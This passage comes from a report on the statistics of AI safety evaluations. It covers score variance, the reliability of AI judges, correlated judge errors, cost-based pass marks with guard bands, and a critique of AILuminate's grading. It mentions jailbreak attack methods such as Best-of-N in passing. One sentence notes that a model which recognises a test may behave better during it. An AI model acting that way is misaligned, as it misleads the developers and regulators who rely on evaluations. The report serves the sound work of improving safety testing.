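Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set. They estimated both for 22 leading models on three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not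 in generalized accuracy. The textbook standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, suits generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy because it includes the chance variation in which questions were selected.

Two tasks with the same average score can also differ in how much scores change on a second test. In NIST's example, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. Table scores would therefore change less than logic scores if testers reran the same questions, but more if they drew new ones.

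*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured how much results varied between problems and between repeated runs of the same problem, using 99 programming problems with five runs each. For the median of 14 systems, differences between problems accounted for 74% of the variance with detailed prompts and 77% with minimal ones. Rerunning the same problems averages out only the remaining quarter or so. For a score meant to generalize to other problems, even unlimited reruns would therefore improve precision no more than adding about 35% more problems and running each once.

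The table shows how much the choice of replication could matter for a model with a true rate of 91% on a 1,000-question test with a pass mark of 90%.

| What changes between replications | Standard deviation of the score | Chance of passing | Same verdict twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the randomness in the model's answers | 0.5 points | 99% | 98% |
| The questions | 0.9 points | 88% | 78% |
| The questions and the prompt wording | 1.3 points | 78% | 66% |
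| The questions, drawn in families of ten similar ones | 1.7 points | 73% | 60% |

The first row uses the 74% from the programming study and assumes that the model's rate on these questions is also 91%. The third row assumes that rewording the prompt shifts the score with a standard deviation of one point. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.3 between a model's results on questions in the same family, such as ten variants of one jailbreak. This multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 questions give only as much precision as about 270 independent ones.

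Correlated results are common in practice. Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* found that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, which is called overdispersion, especially when models act as agents. Their beta-binomial model, in which the chance of success varies instead of being fixed by the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, fitted the data much better on both a mathematics benchmark and an agent benchmark. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws, also found that repeated attempts to find a given flaw were more alike than the binomial model predicts. Ten attempts at one task therefore provide less information than ten independent trials would.

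A rank correlation does not reveal whether a method underestimates the uncertainty in scores. In Buran and Čadek's study, the standard methods substantially underestimated it, but the rankings of agents stayed almost the same (a correlation of at least 0.995).

Reruns also can't show how much a score depends on the prompt or the judge. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates this with simulated ratings of 120 short texts written by language learners. In the simulation, three AI judges each rated every text five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions. The paper uses generalizability theory to split the variance in the ratings into parts due to the texts, the wording, the judge, combinations of these, and run-to-run noise, and then to predict how reliable other designs would be.

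Reruns with the same judge and wording had a reliability of 0.93. With the judge and wording also counted as sources of error, the reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74. Even that figure is for ranking the texts, so it ignores any harshness or leniency that affects all of them equally. With a pass mark, such differences matter, and the corresponding coefficient is 0.67. Putting the three figures into the Peng-Subkoviak calculation, with the pass mark at the median, gives consistencies of 88%, 76% and 73%. (These are verdicts on single texts, not on whole AI models, and the data are artificial, so the numbers only illustrate the method.)

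Spreading ratings over different judges and wordings improves reliability more than repeating the same run. In Kishore's data, five reruns with one judge and one wording raise the coefficient for pass-fail use only from 0.67 to 0.71, while four ratings spread over two judges and two wordings raise it to 0.84. An evaluator who will always use the same three judges can legitimately treat them as a fixed part of the method, which raises the reliability further. The result then describes the opinion of those three judges, which other judges may not share.

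For most release decisions, a replication should at least draw new questions, because users will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark. New questions also show whether training on the benchmark has raised the model's score without making it safer in general. Fixed questions are appropriate when the list itself is the requirement, such as a set of specific instructions that a model must never follow. Prompt wording should vary if users can write their own prompts, but rewording that changes the task creates a new method instead of a replication. Whether to vary the judge is harder to decide, but it should vary if the developer might replace it later, because the verdict should stay the same under a new judge.

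### Separating noise from a difference between methods

Consistency makes it possible to work out how much of the disagreement between two methods is really due to the methods. Suppose a model passes method A with probability a and method B with probability b, and the runs are independent. Two runs of A disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), and two runs of B with probability 2b(1 − b). One run of each disagrees with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

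disagreement due to the methods = (a − b)²

This is zero if the model has the same chance of passing under both methods, however often the verdicts differ. It is never negative, so verdicts from two different methods can't match more often, on average, than repeated verdicts from the same method.

In the twelve-model example, model 7 scores 91 under A and 88 under B. If these are its true rates on tests of 1,000 questions, it passes A 88% of the time and B 3% of the time. The verdicts from one run of A and one run of B would then differ 86% of the time. Verdicts from two runs of the same method would differ 13% of the time on average, so the difference between the methods accounts for the other 72 points, after rounding. Over all twelve models, A and B would disagree on 2.0 verdicts on average, and noise alone would account for 0.6 of those.

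The disagreement in Kishore's simulated ratings can be split in a similar way. With a pass mark at the median, two ratings with the same judge and wording give different verdicts on about 12% of texts. This rises to about 27% when the judges and wordings differ, including in harshness. Keeping the judge and wording fixed would therefore leave a little under half of the disagreement.

The baseline must include the same sources of noise as the comparison itself. In the Bengali jailbreak study from the third section, two judges scored the same responses, so the right baseline is to run each judge twice on those responses. Generating new responses for the baseline would add noise that was absent from the comparison between the judges, and could hide a real difference between them.

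With only a few models, counts of reversed verdicts are too unstable for this subtraction, and scores work better. Suppose the scores in the twelve-model example are single runs instead of true rates, and each method used its own 1,000 independent questions. Noise alone would then make the gap between a model's two scores vary with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The observed standard deviation is 1.13 points, so there is no sign that the methods favour different models. However, the average gap is 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 0.4, so method B is almost certainly stricter. Only more questions would show whether any of the variation around that average is real.

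## Classification accuracy: is the verdict right?

Classification accuracy is the probability that an evaluation's verdict matches the model's true status. Consistency doesn't measure this, because it only compares one run of a method with another, and an evaluation can give the same wrong verdict every time. Measuring accuracy requires a standard for the true status, and licensing exams normally use the candidate's true score.

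### Accuracy against the true score

Accuracy is usually higher than consistency because comparing two runs involves measurement error from both, while comparing one run with the true score involves error from only one. If a model gets the right verdict with probability p, two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is less than p when p is between 0.5 and 1. For example, the model in the previous section with a true rate of 91% gets the right verdict 88% of the time on a 1,000-question test, but gets the same verdict twice only 78% of the time.

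The normal model gives the same result for a group. With a reliability of 0.90 and a pass mark at the median, two runs correlate at 0.90 and give the same verdict on 85.6% of models. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, calculate accuracy from the correlation between one run and the true score. This correlation is the square root of the reliability, or 0.949 here. The angle between the two lines in the geometric picture from the second section therefore shrinks from 25.8 to 18.4 degrees, and accuracy is 1 − 18.4/180 = 89.8%.

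| Reliability | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| 0.80 | 79.5% | 85.2% |
| 0.90 | 85.6% | 89.8% |
| 0.95 | 89.9% | 92.8% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% | 96.8% |

Reruns can also put bounds on the share of wrong verdicts without assuming a normal curve. If a model gets the wrong verdict with probability e, two runs give it different verdicts with probability 2e(1 − e), which lies between e and 2e when e is at most one half. The share of wrong verdicts in a group is therefore between half the share that a rerun would reverse and that full share. In the twelve-model example, rerunning Method A would reverse 0.57 verdicts on average, and 0.33 verdicts would be wrong on average.

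Real exams show a similar gap. Lee analysed a state science test that used three pass marks to sort about 4,200 tenth graders into four levels. The estimated consistency was 0.73 and the estimated accuracy 0.81. About 10% of pupils were placed too high and about 10% too low.

A single accuracy figure can hide a poor record on unsafe models. Suppose a test with a reliability of 0.90 fails the lowest-scoring 100 of 1,000 models. Under the normal model, with the same pass mark for true scores, the results would be:

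| | Truly safe | Truly unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 884 | 16 | 900 |
| Fail | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Total | 912 | 88 | 1,000 |

The test is 95.6% accurate, but it clears 18% of the unsafe models. A developer who cleared every model without testing would be 91% accurate. Lee and Harris describe the same problem in schools. If 95% of pupils have mastered a subject, a teacher who passes everyone is 95% accurate but wrong about every pupil who hasn't mastered it.

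Another weakness of estimating accuracy from a single run is that the simplest methods use the observed score in place of the true one. This treats the actual verdict as correct, as Lee points out, when its correctness is what the developer wants to check. If a model scores 91%, the estimated chance of a correct verdict is 88%. But if its true rate is 89% and it was lucky, the pass was a mistake, and the model would pass a rerun only 17% of the time.

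### What counts as the truth

The true score is also a limited standard of truth. Lee and Harris define it as an average over replications and reject the "platonic" view that it is the real amount of whatever the test is meant to measure. Changing what counts as a replication therefore changes the true score. *Reliability*, a chapter in an online guide to psychometrics, calls the term "something of a misnomer" because the average includes the effects of any flaw in the instrument.

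Suppose 88% of a model's responses are safe, so it should fail at a pass mark of 90%. The judge marks every safe response as safe, but also marks a quarter of the unsafe ones as safe. The model's measured rate will average 88 + 12/4 = 91%, which is its true score under this method.

| Questions | Chance of passing | Same verdict twice | Right by the true score | Right by the responses themselves |
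|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88% | 78% | 88% | 12% |
| 4,000 | 99% | 97% | 99% | 1% |

Adding questions improves both statistics that licensing exams report, while making the false pass almost certain.

Gold labels on the same responses would expose this error, but they are a different standard from the true score, and the two can conflict. Lee and Harris report an example from automated essay marking. In one study, a marking program had a test-retest reliability of 0.80, compared with 0.53 for a single human rater. In another, the settings that made such a program most reliable were not the ones that best predicted human marks.

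For a release decision, the most important standard is whether the model causes harm once people use it. Gold labels are only a substitute for that, because an expert may label a response unsafe that never hurts anyone, or miss one that helps somebody do damage. Saying that an evaluation is "90% accurate" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether accuracy was measured against the method's own true score, gold labels, or harm in use.

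### Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy

Developers without gold labels often check one method against another. If two methods each give the right verdict on 90% of models, how often they agree depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

| Overlap of mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Agreement | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
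| Independent | 81% | 1% | 18% | 82% | 1% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 92% | 7% |
| Complete | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

Accuracy is 90% in every row, while agreement ranges from 80% to 100%. With accuracy fixed, the more often the methods agree, the more likely a shared verdict is to be wrong. At 82% agreement, about 1 in 80 shared verdicts is wrong, and at 100% agreement, 1 in 10 is.

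Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If both methods are judged against the same standard of truth, one of them must be wrong whenever their verdicts differ. Methods A and B disagree about two of the twelve models, so they make at least two mistakes between them. They could also both be wrong about any of the other ten.

The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which three leading AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, chose the better of two responses in 400 cases with trusted answers. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong in 8% of cases would both be wrong in about 5% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

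Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a panel of judges. Three judges averaged 92% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93% of the time. On 300 cases from a safety data set, their majority vote was less accurate than the judges' average (68% versus 71%).

Researchers often summarise this loss as an effective number of judges:

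effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

The three leading judges were worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent ones. Ten judges built from five smaller open models, each run with two different prompts, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an effective number of 2.2 for nine judges. All nine were right on 290 of its items and all nine were wrong on 51, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If the judges also gave the same wrong answer on each of those 51, a unanimous verdict would be wrong 15% of the time. (The effective number describes how precise the panel's average is. As Hossain and colleagues warn, it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.)

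Using judges from different companies did not make their errors more independent. On the main data set, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading judges from different providers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading judges and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the open models were less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

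Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the gold labels, since good judges would all contradict a wrong label. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges made independent mistakes on 5% of the items, the measured error correlation would be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation for the ten judges built from open models. But those judges were right only about 63% of the time, so label errors were a small share of their measured errors. Label errors could matter much more for judges that are 92% accurate.

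A judge can also share errors with the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used strong models to mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When a model gave a wrong answer that the judge would also have given, the judge marked it as correct. As a result, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and sometimes that of models from the same company. If this carries over to safety tests, a judge would falsely pass a candidate that shares its errors, and a second judge with the same errors would confirm the result.

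### Reliability statistics that a perfect judge fails

Gold labels are expensive, so evaluators want a statistic that measures a judge's accuracy without them. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested three candidates from educational testing and found that none of them did.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten statements, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Zhu often replaced a missing statement with a similar-looking sentence that had different content. The gold labels contained no errors because Zhu had built the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each statement was present, and an answer passed if it contained enough of them.

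The judge returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. It was wrong about 4.7% of the individual statements, almost always because it marked a missing statement as present. It made this error on 10.4% of the missing statements, and marked only 0.1% of the present ones as missing. With pass marks from four to seven statements, its pass-fail verdicts matched the gold labels for 90% to 96% of the answers, and nearly all the mismatches were false passes.

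#### KR-20

KR-20, named after Kuder and Richardson, who published it in 1937, measures whether the items on a test tend to go together. For K items marked right or wrong,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

where p is the share of answers that get a particular item right, and the sum runs over the items. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals that sum and KR-20 is 0. If each answer gets either every item right or none, KR-20 is 1. For right-or-wrong items, it is the same as Cronbach's alpha, probably the best-known reliability coefficient.

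On the gold labels, the sum is about 2.47 and the variance of the totals about 4.67, so

KR-20 = 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67) = 0.52

KR-20 was 0.523 on the gold labels and 0.522 on the judge's verdicts. Even a perfect judge would score only 0.52 because Zhu chose the statements in each answer largely at random, so an answer that contains one statement is only slightly more likely to contain another. The coefficient therefore depends much more on the answers than on the judge.

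The close match was partly luck. If the judge had made mistakes at the same rates but at random, KR-20 would have fallen to 0.47, but its mistakes clustered in certain answers, which raised KR-20 again. The 180 answers also cover only 13 questions, so the true difference could be as large as 0.07 in either direction.

Zhu's simulations support the main point more strongly. With the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 when all the answers were of similar quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely. This is the range restriction described in the fourth section. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% got almost the same KR-20 (0.45 and 0.46) because the worse judge marked a more varied set of answers. Zhu criticises Choi and colleagues for treating a related reliability figure below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge.

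#### The dependability index

The dependability index, Φ(λ), seems better suited to pass-fail decisions because it includes the pass mark, λ:

Φ(λ) = average of (true score − λ)² / average of (observed score − λ)²

Measurement error makes the denominator larger than the numerator, so the index Φ(λ) is below 1 unless the scores contain no error. Φ(λ) is a ratio of squared distances, but it is easily confused with the share of correct verdicts because both lie between 0 and 1. If every model's true score is exactly two standard errors above the pass mark, 98% of the verdicts are right, but Φ(λ) is 2² / (2² + 1) = 0.80.

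For Zhu's gold labels, Φ(λ) ranged from 0.54 to 0.68, although a scorer that reproduces them never gives a wrong verdict. With scores as proportions and a pass mark of 0.5, the variance of the true scores is about 0.024, the error variance is 0.022, and the squared distance from the average score to the pass mark is 0.003. The index is therefore roughly

(0.024 + 0.003) / (0.024 + 0.003 + 0.022) = 0.55

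or 0.54 after a small correction. The "error" here comes from the checklist, because the formula treats the ten statements as a sample from a larger pool. Answers that contain six of these ten statements might contain seven or five of another ten.

Lee and Harris explain that indices based on squared distances, such as Φ(λ), give a wrong verdict more weight when the score is far from the pass mark, while consistency and accuracy weight all wrong verdicts equally. An evaluator who cares how far wrong a verdict is may prefer a squared-distance index, but can't read it as a percentage of correct decisions.

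#### Livingston-Lewis accuracy

The Livingston-Lewis procedure from the previous section can also estimate accuracy, and its result is a probability. But it estimated the perfect scorer's accuracy at only 0.75 to 0.85.

| Pass mark | Judge's verdicts that match gold | Livingston-Lewis, judge | Livingston-Lewis, perfect scorer | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
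| 5 | 93% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The procedure estimates how often a verdict based on ten statements would match the verdict based on the whole pool they supposedly came from. Even perfect scoring can't remove the uncertainty of using only ten. Zhu instead asked whether the judge was right about the ten statements actually used.

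At pass marks of 4 and 5, the flawed judge gets better figures than the perfect scorer on both statistics. This is probably because the judge is lenient. Its leniency raised the average score from 5.5 to 6.0, which moved scores away from these pass marks and made the verdicts look more secure. An error that produces false passes can therefore improve the statistics meant to detect unreliable verdicts.

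Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on the gold labels, to see what a perfect judge would get on the same answers. This is easy for anyone who has labels, but they can also measure the judge's accuracy directly. The comparison is mainly useful for exposing a misleading statistic before others rely on it.

The Livingston-Lewis figure suits a release decision better than it suited the audit of Zhu's judge. A developer who tests a model on 1,000 questions normally cares about questions outside the test too, so the choice of questions is a source of error. The developer needs to account for both this error and a judge that is too lenient. The Livingston-Lewis procedure can't detect a lenient judge, and accuracy against gold labels on a fixed set of responses leaves out the choice of questions.

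The study tested one judge and classified single answers, not AI models. Averaging this judge's scores over many answers would mostly cancel its scattered errors, but not its leniency of about half a point per answer. The task was also easier than most safety judgements, because the checklist statements appeared word for word in the answers. The accuracy figures exclude 30 answers for which the judge's output was unusable. Counting those as errors lowers accuracy at a pass mark of five from 93% to 80%.

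### Safety judges against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four specialised safety judges on a harder task. The researchers used five attack methods to try to make four open models comply with 100 harmful requests. People then rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or above counting as harmful. They rated 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper also gives the total as 6,442 and prints the 22% as 78%, but its other figures support the numbers used here.)

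On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than guessing. For example, a widely used classifier from the HarmBench benchmark was right 45% of the time about one model's responses to plain harmful requests, and 58% of the time about another's. Changing the judges' thresholds to make them stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. On one model's responses, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%.

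The judges also tended to be wrong on the same responses. One judge was right on 54% of responses overall, but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

In this study, people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The tested judges would have scored much better with those refusals included, so the results do not mean that safety judges are right only half the time in ordinary use. The results show how badly the judges handle doubtful responses, but they provide little evidence about harmful responses that the first judge missed.

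Doubtful responses can still determine a model's verdict because evaluations often count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many attempts. The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at one request. If a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless responses. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Such errors could lead a developer that sets a limit on attack success to reject a safe model.

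### Whose labels are gold?

An AI judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news article summaries written by 16 automated systems. Three experts and five paid online workers had rated every summary on the same four qualities. One AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the workers'.

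The workers' ratings were too consistent to blame on carelessness. Both panels' averages had reliabilities above 0.7, and each worker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four. The judge's weakness wasn't the cause either, because the experts predicted the workers' ratings just as poorly as the judge did. Using a judge 64 times larger raised the correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left the correlation with the workers near zero.

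The two panels seem to have measured different things. The system that wrote a summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variance in the workers', which is what chance would produce. The workers' ratings depended more on which article the summary described. A developer who used them to decide which of the 16 systems to release would be choosing almost at random, even though the ratings passed the usual reliability checks.

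Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right. They also worked under different conditions, since they could see one another's first-round scores before giving their final ratings. The study covers only one data set, because few other published data sets have separate ratings from two panels. But developers can easily apply its check to safety labels by testing whether a panel's ratings distinguish between models at all before using the panel to validate a judge.

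### Harm after release

Even a perfect panel's labels don't measure how much harm a response would cause. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labeled responses by whether the model complied with a harmful request, so malicious code counted as harmful even if it would not run. This rule is sensible for testing whether safety training works, but it may overstate the danger of a model that complies incompetently. A label can also understate danger, for example when someone combines several harmless-looking answers into a harmful plan.

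Unlike the employer in the second section, AI developers can rarely check their verdicts against later results. A model that fails and stays unreleased causes no harm, so nobody learns whether the verdict was a false fail. Licensing boards have the same difficulty with the candidates they reject. When a model passes, serious harm may be rare, delayed or hidden by the person responsible, and it is often unclear whether that person could have caused it without the model. Developers also add filters and update models after release, so the outcome depends on more than the model they tested.

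Incident reports can reveal some false passes, but an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, especially for a new model with few users. Even close agreement among evaluations made before release doesn't prove that the verdict is right, because a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it can produce misleading results on all of them.

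## Costs of wrong decisions and margins around the pass mark

Accuracy weights all wrong verdicts equally, but false passes and false fails rarely do equal damage. A false fail delays a safe model or makes its developer pay for unnecessary safeguards, while a false pass can give millions of people a model that helps some of them do serious harm. If a false pass does much more harm than a false fail, the pass mark that maximizes accuracy is too lenient.

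The previous section described 1,000 models, 88 of them unsafe, and a test with a reliability of 0.90. Suppose a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false fail. This table counts each false fail as 1 and each false pass as 100.

| Policy | False passes | False fails | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release all 1,000 | 88 | 0 | 91.2% | 8,800 |
| Stop the lowest-scoring 100 | 16 | 28 | 95.6% | 1,628 |
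| Stop the lowest-scoring 259 | 0.4 | 171 | 82.9% | about 210 |
| Stop all 1,000 | 0 | 912 | 8.8% | 912 |

Stopping the lowest-scoring 100 gives the highest accuracy in the table but costs more than releasing nothing. Stopping 259 produces almost four times as many wrong verdicts but costs about an eighth as much, because nearly all of those verdicts are false fails, which cost less than false passes.

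### The cost-ratio rule

The figure of 259 comes from a rule that applies to one model at a time. Let q be the probability that the model is unsafe, given its score and anything else the developer knows, and let L be the cost of a false pass divided by the cost of a false fail. Releasing the model costs q × L on average, and stopping it costs 1 − q. The developer should release it only if

q × L ≤ 1 − q, or equivalently q ≤ 1 / (1 + L)

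If both errors are equally bad, L is 1 and the developer should release any model that is more likely safe than not. This rule also maximises accuracy. If L is 100, the developer should release the model only if the probability that it is unsafe is at most 1/101, or about 0.99%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of odds, requiring the odds that the model is unsafe to be no higher than 1 to L.

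The value of L is a matter of judgment. It compares harm to the public with the losses from a delay, including any benefits users go without. The developer bears much of the loss from a delay but usually only part of the harm from a harmful release, so a regulator might reasonably choose a higher L than the developer would.

### A worked margin

Suppose a model counts as safe if its true rate of safe answers is at least 90%, and the test has 1,000 independent questions. Before the test, the developer treats every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a flat prior). After s safe answers, the true rate has a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and 1,001 − s. The developer needs the smallest s that leaves at most 0.99% of that distribution below 90%.

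With 921 safe answers the probability that the model is unsafe is 1.3%, and with 922 it is 0.97%. The model must therefore score at least 92.2%. A quick approximation gives the same answer. A model exactly at the standard has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.95 points, and a bell curve has 0.99% of its area more than 2.33 standard deviations below its centre:

90 + 2.33 × 0.95 = 92.2

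The required score rises slowly with the cost ratio:

| Cost ratio L | Highest acceptable probability that the model is unsafe | Safe answers needed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 901 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 913 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 922 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 929 |

People who disagree about L by a factor of ten therefore disagree about the pass mark by only about one percentage point. This weakens the objection that the rule is useless because L is unknown.

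The margin reduces false passes but makes safe models more likely to fail. Raising the mark from 900 to 922 lowers the pass probability of a model with a true rate of 89% from 17% to less than 0.1%. But a model with a true rate of 92%, which is safe, now fails more often than it passes. The developer can shrink the margin with a longer test. With 10,000 questions, a score of 90.7% would be enough.

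Adding a margin to the pass mark doesn't eliminate disagreements between methods. In the twelve-model example, raising the mark to 92.2 passes four models under method A and three under method B. Model 9 still passes under A, with a score of 93, and fails under B, with 89. Models 7 and 8 now fail under both, so the methods disagree about one model instead of two, but that reduction depends on the particular scores in this example.

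Two assumptions in this calculation affect the required score. The first is the flat prior. If the developer's earlier models had true rates that averaged 88% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the new one is similar, a high score is more likely to be partly luck, and the required score rises to nearly 93%. The second is that every false pass is equally bad, whether the true rate is 89.9% or 60%. If each error is instead weighted in proportion to the model's distance from 90%, narrow false passes matter less, and about 917 safe answers are enough.

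### Margins in licensing and metrology

Licensing examiners use a simpler version of the same idea. They adjust an expert panel's recommended pass mark by a multiple of the standard error of measurement, the typical noise in a candidate's score. Some medical schools add one standard error so that fewer students pass by luck. An American state that adopts a teacher-licensing test may instead set the pass mark one or two standard errors below the panel's recommendation so that fewer qualified teachers fail.

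Each of these choices implies a cost ratio, even if nobody on the board has one in mind. The table assumes normal noise and a flat prior.

| Pass mark moved by | Chance that someone who scores exactly on the mark is unqualified | Implied cost ratio L |
|---|---|---|
| −1 standard error | 84% | 0.19 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| +1 | 16% | 5.3 |
| +2 | 2.3% | 43 |
| +2.33 | 0.99% | 100 |
| +3 | 0.13% | 740 |

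A state that lowers the pass mark by one standard error in effect treats failing a qualified teacher as about five times as bad as passing an unqualified one. That may be defensible when schools are short of teachers, but it would be a strange choice when testing a model that might help someone build a weapon.

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a formal version of this kind of margin. When a factory measures a part against a specification, the measurement has some uncertainty, so a reading just inside the limit may come from a part just outside it. JCGM 106, a 2012 guide from the international committee that writes the standard guides on measurement uncertainty, therefore separates the tolerance limit, which the part's true value must satisfy, from the acceptance limit, which the reading must satisfy. The gap between them is the guard band. A common choice is two standard uncertainties,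 which corresponds to an L of about 43.

A guard band can make the acceptance limit stricter or more lenient than the tolerance limit. A stricter limit, called guarded acceptance, protects the buyer. With a more lenient limit, called guarded rejection, the inspector rejects only what almost certainly fails. For example, if a radar's standard uncertainty is 2% of the reading, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h should not issue a ticket below about 107 km/h. A developer who withholds a model only after clear proof of danger is also using guarded rejection.

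AI evaluators could also follow metrology in counting more than the variation between repeated measurements. A laboratory's stated uncertainty normally includes uncertainty about calibration and measurement conditions. The margin of 2.2 points covers only the random variation from drawing 1,000 independent questions. If the questions come in families of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family as in the fifth section, the required score rises to about 94%.

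If a judge has a known bias, the developer should shift the pass mark to correct for it before adding the margin. The judge from the previous section marks a quarter of unsafe responses as safe, so a model with a true rate of exactly 90% would score 92.5% on average, and the developer should add the margin to 92.5%. Without this shift, a model that is only 89.6% safe would average 92.2% and pass about half the time, even though the margin was meant to make that very rare.

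### AILuminate's grades

Few public benchmarks have pass marks meant for release decisions. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, comes close. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a single overall grade designed for yes-or-no questions from non-experts, such as whether to release or buy a system. An evaluator made up of several models labels whether each response violates the benchmark's rules. The grade depends mostly on the tested system's share of violating responses divided by that of a reference system.

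| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses are violations |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

MLCommons sets the reference rate by taking the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and using the worse of their two scores. At least two such systems therefore always earn a Good or better. Every grade except Excellent is relative to this reference, so a Good means "about as safe as a good small open model", and a buyer still has to decide whether that is safe enough. A system can drop a grade without changing if the reference improves.

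Ghosh and colleagues list three sources of error: the choice of prompts, random variation in responses and mistakes by the evaluator, which they consider the largest. They tuned the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable responses. They acknowledge that a system's error band can span several grades, but argue that the evaluator makes the same mistakes about the reference system, which substantially reduces the effect on the ratio.

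This reply is only partly right. The ratio would not change if the evaluator doubled every system's measured violation rate. But false alarms on acceptable responses add roughly the same number of points to every rate, which pushes all the ratios towards 1. Suppose the evaluator catches every violation but also flags 2% of acceptable responses, and the reference system's true violation rate is 1%.

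| True violation rate | True ratio | True grade | Measured rate | Measured ratio | Measured grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4 | Very Good | 2.4% | 0.80 | Good |
| 1% (reference) | 1.0 | Good | 3.0% | 1.00 | Good |
| 2% | 2.0 | Fair | 4.0% | 1.33 | Good |
| 4% | 4.0 | Poor | 5.9% | 1.99 | Fair |

The evaluator's false alarms therefore make systems worse than the reference look better than they are. A system with twice the reference's violations gets the same grade as the reference. The Excellent grade has no reference system to offset the false alarms, so at a 2% false-alarm rate even a perfectly safe system could not earn it. The 2% figure is invented, but any substantial false-alarm rate has a similar effect. MLCommons could reduce this effect by estimating the false-alarm rate from human labels and correcting both scores before dividing one by the other.

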